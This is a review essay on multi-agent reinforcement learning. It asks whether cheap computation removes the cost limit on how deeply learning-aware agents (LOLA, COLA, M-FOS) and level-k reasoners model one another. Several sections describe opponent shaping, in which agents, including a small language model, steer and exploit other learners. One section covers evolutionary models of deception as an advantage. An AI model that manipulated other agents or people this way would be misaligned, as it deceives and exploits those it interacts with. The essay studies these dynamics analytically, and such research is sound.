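# Whether cheap computation removes the cost limit on deeper learning awareness among AI agents

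## Learning-aware agents and the argument from cheap computation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error in an environment containing other programs that are also learning. Each agent has a policy, a rule that maps its situation to its actions, and adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Most of the algorithms come from the single-agent case and assume that the environment stays fixed, but with several learners, every update one agent makes changes the problem the others face. An agent that treats its opponents as fixed is called a naive learner. ("Opponent" is the field's word for any other participant, hostile or not.) A learning-aware agent accounts for the fact that others are learning and for how they learn. It can then use opponent shaping, which means choosing its own behaviour or updates to steer what another agent learns.

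Once one agent accounts for how others learn, another can expect this and plan accordingly, and a third can expect that. The definitions set no limit on this sequence. Economists and biologists have studied a similar sequence in models of human reasoning, and many of their evolutionary models limit its depth by giving each extra step a cost. AI agents run on hardware that gets cheaper every year, so that cost might shrink towards nothing. Whether the sequence would then continue forever depends on what the steps consist of and how much each one benefits the agent.

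### The prisoner's dilemma and the naive learner

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
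| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating. In a single round, both players therefore defect and get −2, although both would prefer the −1 they would get by cooperating. In the iterated version, the same players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier moves, which makes other outcomes stable. It is an equilibrium for both players to always defect, but also for both to play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. When both play tit-for-tat, each gets −1 a round.

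The players in this experiment remember only the previous round, so five probabilities describe a policy completely: the chance of cooperating at the start and after each of the four possible outcomes. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' policy parameters, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) for their expected returns, with later rounds discounted. A naive learner takes small steps uphill on its own return:

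θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁, the direction in which small changes to agent 1's policy raise V₁ fastest, and δ is the step size. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners learnt to defect and ended at an average of −1.98 a round.

### The LOLA update

LOLA, the learning rule that Foerster and colleagues proposed, changes the objective. The agent maximises its return after the opponent's next learning step:

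V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Δθ₂ is the naive step that agent 1 expects agent 2 to take, and η is the size of that step. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Now differentiate with respect to θ₁. The first term returns the naive gradient. The second depends on θ₁ in two places, and Foerster and colleagues kept only the dependence that runs through Δθ₂, since that is where agent 1 affects what agent 2 learns. The LOLA update follows:

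θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The last piece, the second-order term, does the shaping. One factor, ∇₂V₁, measures how agent 1's return responds when agent 2's policy moves. The other, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how agent 1's policy bends the direction of agent 2's next step. Their product pushes agent 1 towards policies under which agent 2, while improving its own return, moves in a direction that suits agent 1. (Variants differ in what they keep. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, use every term of the expansion, and an "exact" version skips the expansion and differentiates the shifted return directly.)

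A stripped-down case shows the term at work. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability c in every round, while agent 1 cooperates with probability p after agent 2 has cooperated and with probability q after it has defected. Agent 1 then cooperates at an overall rate a = q + (p − q)c. With the payoffs above, cooperating costs a player 1 and hands the other player 2, so without discounting the average returns are

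V₁ = −2 − a + 2c and V₂ = −2 − c + 2a

The slope of agent 2's return in c is −1 + 2(p − q), so agent 2 learns to cooperate only if agent 1 rewards cooperation enough that p − q exceeds one half. A naive agent 1 never reaches that threshold. Its gradient is −c for p and −(1 − c) for q, so it lowers both and ends up defecting unconditionally. The shaping term adds 2η(2 − p + q) to the gradient for p and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for q. For any η above one half, p rises while q falls, and agent 1 moves toward tit-for-tat.

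Results in the full game were similar. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 20.8% for pairs of naive agents.

### Higher orders

LOLA assumes a naive opponent. An agent that expects LOLA from its opponent can put the LOLA step where the naive step stood, and the substitution can go on from there. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, write the whole sequence as a recursion. They work with losses; in terms of returns the signs flip. Let uₙ be agent 1's update at order n and wₙ agent 2's, with a common step size α. Then

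uₙ₊₁ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + wₙ)

wₙ₊₁ = α ∇₂V₂(θ₁ + uₙ, θ₂)

starting from u₋₁ = w₋₁ = 0. At the start the opponent does not move at all, so u₀ is the naive step. The next update, u₁, is LOLA in its exact form, and u₂ belongs to an agent that expects LOLA from the other side. Naive learning is thus order 0, LOLA is order 1, and an order-n agent assumes that its opponent is of order n − 1. The number counts nested assumptions and should not be confused with the order of the derivatives, which runs one ahead: LOLA already needs second derivatives, and an order-2 agent needs third derivatives.

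Each order's assumption is correct only for an opponent one order below. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. Willi and colleagues call a pair of updates consistent when each agent's assumption about the other's update is correct. The updates of two agents of equal order n are not, in general, consistent at any finite n, and whether they converge as n grows is a separate problem.

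### Taking a longer view

An agent of this kind looks only one opponent step ahead, however many assumptions it nests. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, call LOLA myopic for that reason. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a "meta-game" in which each move is an entire episode of the underlying game. The agent observes the policies that both players used last, picks its next policy and collects the return from that episode. The opponent then updates by whatever rule it has. In the matrix games, after 100 such moves, a standard reinforcement-learning or evolutionary algorithm adjusts how the agent picks policies, so as to raise the total return. The method doesn't require anyone to specify the opponent's learning rule or differentiate through it, because the agent learns from experience which sequences of policies lead the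 opponent to play in ways that raise the agent's return.

Looking further ahead works much better against a naive learner. M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round and the naive learner −2.14, which is worse than mutual defection. LOLA, with a perfect model of the same opponent's next step, averaged −1.30 to the opponent's −1.52. M-FOS first played something like tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative, then switched back and forth between extortion and plain defection. This exploited a gradient learner's inability to reach its best response in one step.

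Later work has mostly tried to make this approach simpler or less demanding. M-FOS needs one policy for the meta-game and another for the game itself. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) merges the two into a single recurrent network that keeps its memory across several of the opponent's updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applies the idea to a small language model, replacing the recurrent memory with a running count of past outcomes in the prompt. The shaper updates its weights once every five episodes, and the opponent updates after each one. In the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, the shaper steered the opponent into positions it could exploit.

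The division between shapers and naive learners can also disappear. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models partly against each other and partly against randomly drawn fixed strategies. The models learned to identify their co-player and adapt within an episode, so they are naive learners on that fast timescale. They are also learning-aware on a slower timescale, because their weight updates exploited the same adaptability in others. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, searched over many simulated lifetimes for an update rule. The rule they found behaves like a shaper, although once deployed it uses only its agent's own experience and payoffs. It had the best average score in their tournaments, ahead of methods that could inspect their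 opponents' policies or parameters.

"Deeper" can therefore mean that an agent nests more assumptions (I expect you to expect me to learn) or that it follows the opponent's learning over a longer stretch. These cannot be measured on one scale. M-FOS has no order in the recursive sense, because it contains no nested model of any agent, and two M-FOS agents can train against each other without the regress that nesting produces. The argument from cheap computation is mainly about order, but it could also apply to following learning for longer, since simulating a hundred opponent updates takes more computation than simulating one.

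### Level-k reasoning

Economists use a similar ladder to describe how players reason about a game before playing it. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) credits this level-k model to Nagel's 1995 work. A level-0 player does not reason about others and, in Gill and Rosokha's version, picks at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every level from 1 upwards defects, so players' choices can't distinguish these levels. Gill and Rosokha therefore had 394 students choose whole strategies for the repeated game from a menu of ten and, at the first and last games, report what they expected others to choose. Two students might both pick "always defect", but one would be at level 1 because she expected random play, and the other at level 2 because she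 expected opponents to pick "always defect" themselves.

Levels of reasoning in level-k models closely but imperfectly resemble orders of learning awareness. A level-k player responds to behaviour it takes as given, while an order-n agent responds to a learning process and tries to influence it. Much of the evolutionary work on depth is about levels, so its results apply to orders only by analogy, and the analogy may not always hold.

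### Invasion and evolutionary stability

The claim that a population climbs a ladder needs an account of how populations change, and evolutionary game theory has a simple one. Individuals of various types meet at random and play, and types with above-average payoffs grow as a share of the population. In the standard equation, the replicator dynamic, the share pᵢ of type i changes at the rate pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄), where vᵢ is the type's expected payoff in the current population and v̄ is the average over everyone. The equation can describe biological reproduction or, as Bouteiller and colleagues note, people imitating whoever does best. A rare type invades if it grows from a tiny share. Nearly everyone it meets is an incumbent, so it invades if it gets a higher payoff against incumbents than they get against one another.

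A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Maynard Smith and Price brought the idea into wide use in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the formal definition. With π(x | y) as the payoff to x against y, σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, either π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or those two are equal and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ). The second condition covers newcomers that do as well against incumbents as incumbents do against each other; the incumbents must then do better against the newcomers than the newcomers do among themselves. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no such strategy, and a population that can always be invaded may cycle through strategies instead of improving.

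The competing types can be learning rules as well as fixed strategies. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) let learning rules compete and found that selfish learning, in which each learner tries to increase only its own payoff, is unstable in most classical two-player repeated games. Selection on long-run payoffs favoured rules that also give some weight to the other player's payoff. This changes the learner's objective and need not involve a higher order of learning awareness.

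Foerster and colleagues report results for LOLA, the first level of learning awareness. Two naive learners earn −1.99 each, while a LOLA agent earns −1.28 against a naive learner, so a rare LOLA agent invades a naive population. Naive learners cannot then reinvade, because they earn −1.54 against LOLA agents, less than the −1.04 that LOLA agents earn against each other.

### The argument from cheap computation

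Those figures include no charge for LOLA's extra calculation. Let gₙ be the advantage of one more order, meaning what a rare agent of order n + 1 earns against order-n incumbents minus what the incumbents earn among themselves. In the example g₀ is 0.71 a round. Let cₙ be the added cost of that order in the same units. The deeper agent invades when gₙ exceeds cₙ, and the cost limit is the claim that escalation stops where cₙ overtakes gₙ. The argument that cheap computation removes this limit runs:

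1. In evolutionary models, cost is what stops the escalation.
2. For AI agents, that cost is mainly computation.
3. Computation keeps getting cheaper.
4. When the cost is negligible, an agent one order deeper than the incumbents out-earns them, at every order.

Therefore populations of AI agents climb to ever higher orders without limit.

This argument is a reconstruction; few authors defend all of it, and someone who holds one premise need not hold the rest. The clearest support for the first premise comes from *On the Evolution of Choice Principles*, in which Franke and Galeazzi set levels of reasoning against each other over 10,000 randomly generated games. Without costs, it appeared that level k + 1 could always invade a population of only level-k utility maximisers. With a cost that rose with k, stable mixtures of low levels could form. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of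 Reasoning*, reach a cost limit without evolution. Their players reason as if weighing the cost of thinking further against a benefit that depends on the game's payoffs.

The second premise is harder to attribute to a particular source. Willi and colleagues do observe that computing the recursion to a high order may take a lot of computation. But Foerster and colleagues attribute the difficulty of order 2 to the high variance of third-derivative terms that an agent must estimate from play, and they call the calculation tractable where exact values are available. Order 1, at least, can already take very little computation. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 learning agents, naive or LOLA, for thousands of steps in seconds on a consumer graphics card, though only in one-shot games small enough for a closed formula.

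Falling prices are the best-documented part of the argument. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of language-model output at a given level of benchmark performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. It also cites slower rates from Erol and colleagues for the cost of solving mathematics problems, 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. These are prices for a fixed quality of answer. Nobody quotes a price for an extra order of learning awareness, which is a different quantity.

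The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If cₙ goes to zero, the condition for invasion becomes gₙ > 0, and cheap computation doesn't affect the sign of gₙ. For levels of reasoning, Franke and Galeazzi's simulations suggest that moving up a level remains advantageous. For orders of learning awareness, g₀ is positive in the prisoner's dilemma, but the argument also requires g₁, g₂ and every later gₙ to be positive. It also assumes that payoffs determine which AI agents multiply, as in the replicator dynamic.

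Foerster and colleagues asked in their experiments whether LOLA leads to "an arms race of ever higher order corrections" or whether two LOLA agents form a stable pair. They found no gain from adding one more order of correction in the prisoner's dilemma. They still expected that someone could find a way to exploit LOLA learners, just as LOLA exploits naive learners, unless LOLA was an equilibrium among learning rules.

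## Whether cost is what limits depth of reasoning in evolutionary models

Most evolutionary models of reasoning depth are meant to explain why people reason so few levels deep. In experiments with unfamiliar games, most people reason one or two levels deep and very few reach level 3, as Mohlin notes in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (2009). A cost of deeper reasoning would explain this, but so would anything else that removes the benefit of the next level, and in that case cheaper computation would change little. The argument that cheap computation removes the limit on depth relies on models in which cost is the limit, and there are fewer of these than the argument suggests.

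### When one more level pays

The invasion condition gₙ > cₙ compares a rare newcomer with a population in which everyone else is alike. Populations are usually mixed, so a more general form is useful. Let x be the current mix of levels, vₖ(x) the average payoff of a level-k player against that mix, and C(k) the cost of reasoning at level k. Level k + 1 gains ground on level k when

vₖ₊₁(x) − vₖ(x) > C(k + 1) − C(k)

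The payoff advantage of deeper reasoning depends on which other types are in the population, so it changes as deeper types spread. Cheaper computation lowers only the added cost of reasoning more deeply. If the advantage falls to zero by itself, lowering the cost can at most keep the deeper type from declining.

Franke and Galeazzi provide the numbers for a worked case. In their random games each player had between two and ten actions, and every payoff was a whole number from 0 to 10. These are the average payoffs of utility maximisers, players who choose the action with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs, when reasoning is free:

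| | Against level 0 | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 | Against level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | 6.735 | 6.749 | 6.739 | 6.873 | 6.755 |
| **Level 1** | 7.126 | 6.650 | 6.649 | 6.610 | 6.954 |
| **Level 2** | 6.642 | 7.413 | 6.979 | 6.857 | 6.961 |
| **Level 3** | 6.636 | 6.946 | 7.627 | 7.152 | 7.162 |
| **Level 4** | 6.780 | 7.038 | 7.314 | 7.734 | 7.388 |

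A level-1 newcomer among level-0 players earns 7.126, which is 0.391 more than the 6.735 they earn among themselves. For the next three steps up, the newcomer's advantage is 0.763, 0.648 and 0.582. Suppose each level has a cost s higher than the level below it. Franke and Galeazzi found that when s exceeds about 0.391, everyone ends up at level 0, because the advantage of moving to level 1 is smaller than the added cost. When s lies between 0.313 and 0.391, the population settles into a mixture of levels 0 and 1. The payoffs in the table imply that level 1 makes up about 8% of a mixture of these two levels when s is 0.35, and 39% when s is 0.2. Here lowering the cost of reasoning does lead to more of it, as the premise assumes.

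The same figures also show that players benefit from being one level ahead of their opponent, and that greater depth isn't an advantage against everyone. A level-2 player earns less against level 0 than level-0 players earn against each other. Level 0 can even invade a population of level-1 players when nothing is deducted from payoffs for deeper reasoning, because it earns 6.749 against them and they earn only 6.650 among themselves.

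Franke and Galeazzi also included a different kind of player, the regret minimiser. The regret of an action is the payoff a player misses by not having chosen the best reply to what the other player did, and a regret minimiser picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Deeper versions first rule out the actions that shallower regret minimisers would never choose. After two levels, further reasoning never changed their choices in the sample. A population of level-2 regret minimisers earns 7.053 among themselves, and no utility maximiser in the simulation can invade it. Level 1 comes closest with 7.017, and level 4 earns only 6.619. Reasoning is free in this comparison, so the endless climb that Franke and Galeazzi describe occurs only when utility maximisers compete with each other. (They point out that their utility maximisers hold arbitrary beliefs and might do better with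 more sensible ones.)

### Paying for the ability to deceive

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models a higher cognitive level as an advantage in deceiving others. Each individual has a cognitive level, with higher levels costing more, and preferences that may differ from the payoffs that determine how fast its type spreads. When two individuals of different levels meet, the one with the higher level has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the other's preferences and chooses what the other will believe about the deceiver's move. If the deception fails, or if both have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only their own move.

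Their central quantity is the effective cost of deception. Write κ(n) for the extra cost of level n over the lowest level, and q(n) for the probability that a level-n individual deceives someone at the lowest level. The effective cost is the smallest value of κ(n)/q(n) over all higher levels, which amounts to the lowest available price per successful deception. Heller and Mohlin compare it with the deviation gain, the most a player could gain by departing alone from a given outcome. An outcome is efficient if it maximises the sum of the two payoffs. They prove that an efficient outcome can be stable if and only if its deviation gain is smaller than the effective cost of deception. (The result applies to games without exact ties in which each player can hold the other below the efficient payoff.)

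With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation is efficient and has a deviation gain of 1. Suppose there is one higher level of reasoning, which costs 0.3 and lets a player deceive a lower-level opponent half the time. The effective cost is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. This is less than the deviation gain, so mutual cooperation isn't stable. If the higher level cost 0.6 instead, the effective cost would be 1.2, which exceeds the gain, and cooperation could last.

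Another of their theorems shows that, however low the cost of deception, only efficient play can be stable in games of this kind. Together, the two results imply that no population in the prisoner's dilemma is stable once the effective cost falls below 1. They don't determine what happens next. The population might climb to higher levels, or it might climb for a while, collapse and start again. A low cognitive cost doesn't cause this instability in a game whose efficient outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. The deviation gain there is zero, so a higher level brings no benefit to offset its cost, and the outcome is stable at any positive cost.

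Rock-paper-scissors fits the premise best. Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population of players in which different levels of reasoning coexist. Higher levels beat lower ones, players at the same level play the game's ordinary equilibrium, and the higher levels' winnings just cover their extra costs. A simplified version shows how the number of levels depends on the cost. Suppose the higher level always wins, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each level costs c more than the one below. A player who moves from level n to level n + 1 wins against level n instead of drawing, and draws with level n + 1 instead of losing. If xₙ is the share of the population at level n, the move gains xₙ + xₙ₊₁. Everyone earns the same when this sum equals c for every pair of neighbouring levels, and since the shares must add up to 1, there must be about 2/c levels. That makes 20 levels when c is 0.1 and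 200 when it is 0.01. But the lower cost per level doesn't reduce the average player's total reasoning cost. With equal shares at every level, that total is 0.95 in the first case and 0.995 in the second.

### Free reasoning that stops paying

Economists have also studied reasoning that costs nothing. In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, Stahl (1991) asked whether evolution could justify the usual assumption that players in a game are extremely intelligent. His population contains "dumb" players, each of whom always repeats one action, and a hierarchy of smart ones. A smart-1 player knows how many dumb players there are and what they do. A smart-2 player also knows what the smart-1 players do, and so on up to a highest level. This assumption is generous to the smart players because their information is always exact as well as free.

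Stahl's clearest result is for games in which repeated reasoning about what a rational opponent might do leaves only one possible action, such as defection in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Dumb players who happen to use that action survive, and all other dumb players die out. Every smart level also survives, but none takes over. Payoffs depend only on what players do, so once the bad actions have disappeared, smart players and the surviving dumb players earn the same.

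In this model, intelligence helps only while there are still mistakes to exploit, and its benefit shrinks as selection removes the players who make them. A permanent fitness penalty for intelligence, however small, would eventually outweigh that benefit. Removing the penalty would save the smart players from extinction but would not give smart-5 players any lasting advantage over smart-1 players.

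Mohlin also left out the cost of reasoning, to avoid speculating about its size, and compared different kinds of game. Level-0 players choose at random. Everyone else assumes that all others are at lower levels, knows the relative shares of those levels and plays a best response. How far evolution favours depth then depends heavily on the game:

- In a coordination game, where both players want to make the same choice, every level from 1 upwards picks the best reply to random play. Level 0 dies out, and the other levels keep their initial relative shares.
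- In the Hawk-Dove game, it pays to be aggressive against someone who yields and to yield to someone aggressive. No population made up of a single level is stable, because if everyone acts alike, the other action pays more. The population settles on a certain proportion of hawks, and many mixtures of levels can produce it.
- In the Travelers' Dilemma, two players each name a claim. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the player who named it also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty of the same size. The best reply is to claim slightly less than the other player, so higher levels win.

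The Travelers' Dilemma comes close to supporting the argument from cheap computation, but deeper reasoning eventually stops helping. With claims up to 200 and a bonus of 2, a level-1 player claims 196. Each further level lowers the claim by 1, so it takes nearly 200 levels to reach the lowest claim. Mohlin proved that only levels high enough to reach it survive. Players at those levels all make the same claim and earn the same amount. The size of the game therefore limits useful depth, though the limit may be high.

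Players who don't reason at all can make up most of the population. Mohlin constructed a game with three actions in which the best reply to random play earns 8 against one of the actions but 0 against itself. Level-1 players, who choose this reply, therefore earn nothing when they meet each other, while level-0 players, who choose at random, average 5/3 against them. Level-1 players do better than level-0 players only when they are rare enough to meet mostly level-0 players. The stable share of level 0 is 15/19, or about 79%, even though the model deducts nothing from players' payoffs for reasoning.

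Deeper reasoning can also be a handicap if opponents recognise it. Mohlin considered a version in which players recognise opponents of their own level or below. Two high-level players in the Travelers' Dilemma then both name the lowest claim and earn very little. A low-level player can't recognise a high-level opponent and names a high claim, which the opponent undercuts only slightly, so both earn more than two high-level players would. In one example with levels up to 3, the population settled at about 24% level 1, 13% level 2 and 64% level 3. The journal version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), finds that lower and higher levels also coexist under plausible conditions in the level-k model. It extends the results to players who learn, where a level-k player applies k rounds of best replies to the average of past play. This brings the model a little closer to learning awareness.

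### Predicting someone who is also learning

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, studied levels of reasoning defined by how an agent models its opponent's learning. A level-0 agent tracks how often its opponent chooses each option. A level-1 agent assumes that its opponent does this and infers the opponent's current beliefs from its choices. A level-2 agent has to infer both whether its opponent is level 0 or level 1 and what that opponent has learnt. All the agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and, apart from some random variation, choose the action with the higher expected payoff in the coming round. They are learning-aware in the sense that they predict another agent's learning, but they don't try to steer it.

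Devaine and colleagues simulated agents of levels 0 to 4 playing two games against every level, including their own. In hide and seek, one player wins when the two choices match, and the other wins when they differ. In battle of the sexes, both players want to coordinate, but each prefers a different option. They simulated each pairing 500 times, with 512 rounds each time, and put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamic.

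In hide and seek, each level beat all the levels below it, but it won less against opponents further below it. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost. An agent at level 4 considers more possible opponents than an agent at level 1 but has the same moves to learn from, so it predicts a simple opponent less accurately. A cheaper processor would not remove this loss of accuracy, because the agent would still have the same moves to learn from.

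Battle of the sexes gave very different results. Pairs of level-0 agents and pairs of level-1 agents failed to coordinate, while pairs of different levels did well. From level 2 upwards, agents also did well with partners of their own level. Each agent assumes that its partner is simpler than itself, but the two agents in these pairs usually made different guesses about each other's level. For example, one level-2 agent would treat its partner as level 0 while the other treated its partner as level 1, so they behaved like an unequal pair. Levels above 2 brought no further benefit. Level-1 agents had the highest payoffs of all when they met more sophisticated partners.

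Under selection, level 0 disappeared in both games. When agents played only hide and seek, levels 1, 2 and 3 then died out in turn and level 4 took over. When they played only battle of the sexes, the population approached one third level 1 and two thirds level 2. When the environment mixed both games, most of the population stayed below level 4 once cooperative games were common enough, and the share of cooperative games needed was lower when games were longer. The results changed little when Devaine and colleagues added simple reinforcement learners and players who always used the Nash equilibrium, except that the reinforcement learners could survive when games were very short.

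Devaine and colleagues conclude that biological costs aren't needed to explain why people reason to a limited depth. Their results support this for populations with enough cooperation. Under pure competition, the highest available level won despite the informational cost, so that cost alone did not stop escalation. Level 4 was the highest level they simulated, so the results don't show whether escalation would have continued beyond it. In the prisoner's dilemma, all their agents defect whatever their level.

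### Errors that accumulate

A longer chain of reasoning has more steps at which it can go wrong. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) studied this in the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing either to take 80% of a pot of money or to pass. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with each pass. In the four-step version, the first player can take 0.4 at once, or could end up with 6.4 if both players always pass. A player who knows that the other will take at the next step does better to take now, and applying this reasoning repeatedly leads back to taking at the first step.

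Each strategy in Lenaerts and colleagues' model combines a belief about when others will take with a number of reasoning steps, or level, from 0 to 4. Each step may move the planned taking point one turn earlier, but with probability ε it lands one turn too early or too late. Successful strategies spread by imitation in a population of 500. Lenaerts and colleagues chose the error rate and the strength of selection that best matched a well-known experiment with human players, which gave an ε of about 0.19. With these settings and no cost of reasoning, level 2 was the most common and level 4 the rarest. When they added a cost that rose steadily with the level, the pattern of beliefs changed only once the cost per level became excessive.

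Optimism evolved together with this limited depth. The strategy that did best under strong selection started from the belief that nobody would ever take, then reasoned three steps back. Players who use it tend to take about halfway through the game, when the pot is already much larger. A population of these players can resist players who take at the first step if reasoning is noisy enough. When ε was 0.06 or lower, taking immediately without any reasoning beat the optimistic strategy. The result also depends on how the reasoning process is modelled. Two other versions of that process fitted the experiment best with mostly level-0 and level-1 players, and low levels also dominated in a version of the game where the pot doesn't grow.

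Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, let players differ in the direction of their errors as well. The chance of taking at each point in the game is a list of probabilities, σ, and each step of reasoning multiplies this list by the same matrix M, which contains the best replies and the errors. After k steps,

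σ(k) = σ(0) M(ε)ᵏ

Errors in early steps therefore carry over into all later ones. At an error rate of 0.19, a player completes two steps without an error 66% of the time and four steps only 43% of the time. At 0.06, four steps succeed 78% of the time. In the six-step game under strong selection, the higher error rate led to a population of only level-1 players. At the lower rate, level 2 was the most common, at 60 to 68%. At both rates, the most successful players erred toward waiting longer for a larger pot.

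Saponara and colleagues describe this accumulation of errors as an implicit cost of reasoning. If the errors come from careless calculation, cheaper computation could allow more careful calculation and somewhat deeper reasoning, but faster calculation wouldn't help if they come from missing information about the opponent. Even in the first case the gain may be small, since cutting the error rate by two thirds raised the most common level of reasoning only from 1 to 2.

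### Selection on how players learn

The models so far mostly compare players who reason to different depths. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let selection act on a learning rule. At each step, one player compares its current payoff π with the payoff π′ that the other action would have earned, and switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π)))

The number β measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At β = 0, the player switches half the time whatever the payoffs are, and at a very high β it switches only when switching improves its payoff. Players learn this way over many rounds, and their average payoffs determine which values of β spread. Higher sensitivity carries no built-in penalty, so one might expect it to increase without limit.

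In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, sensitivity kept increasing. More sensitive players learnt to defect more reliably and earned more than their opponents, while average payoffs in the population fell. In many snowdrift games, which have the same structure as Hawk-Dove, sensitivity stopped increasing at a finite value, 5.58 in one example. In some stag hunts, where two players do best by cooperating but defection is safer, the population split into a group of very sensitive learners and a group that chose almost at random.

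In the snowdrift game, each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields. Suppose an erratic player with β = 2 meets a sensitive one with β = 16. In its worse equilibrium, the erratic player earns only 0.1, and it tries the other action with probability 0.45 even though this reduces its payoff to 0. The sensitive player then has a reason to yield, which moves the pair to the equilibrium the erratic player prefers. There the erratic player earns 1.5 and would earn 1.0 by switching, so its probability of switching drops to 0.27. Over time the erratic player earns more because the sensitive one responds so reliably to its mistakes.

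None of these players has a model of its opponent, so their sensitivity to payoffs is not depth of reasoning. Couto and colleagues still show that selection can act against an improvement in learning, even one with no cost, when opponents are learning too. They also found games with a finite stopping point for each of four other learning rules, so the result does not depend on one formula.

### Games that keep being new

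Stahl's lucky players survive because they face the same game repeatedly. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) shows how different the results are when the game keeps changing. In its model, players move one after another through a fixed decision tree, but the outcomes at the ends of the branches vary from game to game, and new outcomes are added over time. Each player knows how much they value each outcome but doesn't know at first how much the others value it.

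Naive players learn each new game from scratch. The first time they face it, they can base their choice only on their own payoffs. Robalino and Robson allow them to be perfectly rational from the second time onwards, so the result doesn't depend on naive players being stupid. Sophisticated players learn which outcomes others prefer by watching their choices, and can then predict behaviour in games that nobody has played before.

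Sophisticated players have an advantage because there are far fewer preferences to learn than games. If two players move in turn with two actions each, every game has four end points. With 100 possible outcomes, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, different games, but the sophisticated player only has to learn the other's preference between 4,950 pairs of outcomes. Robalino and Robson let the number of games played between one new outcome and the next grow as (N + n)^α, where N is the initial number of outcomes and n is the number added since. When each player has A actions, their main theorem covers every α between 1 and A² − 1. In that range, sophisticated players eventually learn practically all the preferences they need, while naive players face new situations practically all the time. The share of players who learn others' preferences and make the best use of them then approaches 100% in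 every role except that of the last mover, who has no later player's choices to predict.

This remains true if sophistication has a small enough cost per game. A naive rule will be wrong in a fixed fraction of new games, so its losses never disappear. Robalino and Robson add that naive players may need more memory, because they have to remember whole games while sophisticated players remember only preferences. Counting all costs might therefore favour sophistication even more. Their argument is the strongest answer to Stahl in the literature covered here, and an AI agent that constantly meets new tasks and partners may well be closer to their model than to his.

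The theorem is mainly about the step from not modelling others' preferences to modelling them. In a longer tree, early movers need some nested reasoning because they must learn the preferences of players who are themselves predicting later moves. The length of the tree limits this nesting, and further depth is not useful once players know the relevant preferences and respond correctly. The advantage of sophistication also depends on how fast new outcomes arrive. If they arrive too fast, even sophisticated players can't keep up. If they arrive too slowly, naive players have seen most situations before, and even a small cost of sophistication could give the naive players the advantage.

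Robalino and Robson also assume large populations of players who meet at random. One player's choices then have no noticeable effect on what others learn, so nobody has a reason to hide their preferences. They acknowledge that with a single player in each role, a player could benefit from acting against their own preferences to mislead a later opponent. Their proof does not cover opponent shaping, which relies on influencing what others learn.

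### What a fall in cost would change

The models give different answers to the question of what would happen if reasoning became cheaper.

| Model | What limits depth | Effect of cheaper reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Franke and Galeazzi, utility maximisers only | The charge for each level | Depth rises |
| Heller and Mohlin, rock-paper-scissors | The charge for each level | More levels coexist |
| Heller and Mohlin, prisoner's dilemma | The effective cost of deception | Below a threshold, no population is stable |
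| Stahl, one rationalisable action | Simple players who already act correctly | Smart players survive, but no level takes over |
| Mohlin, coordination and Hawk-Dove | Higher levels earn no lasting advantage | No general rise |
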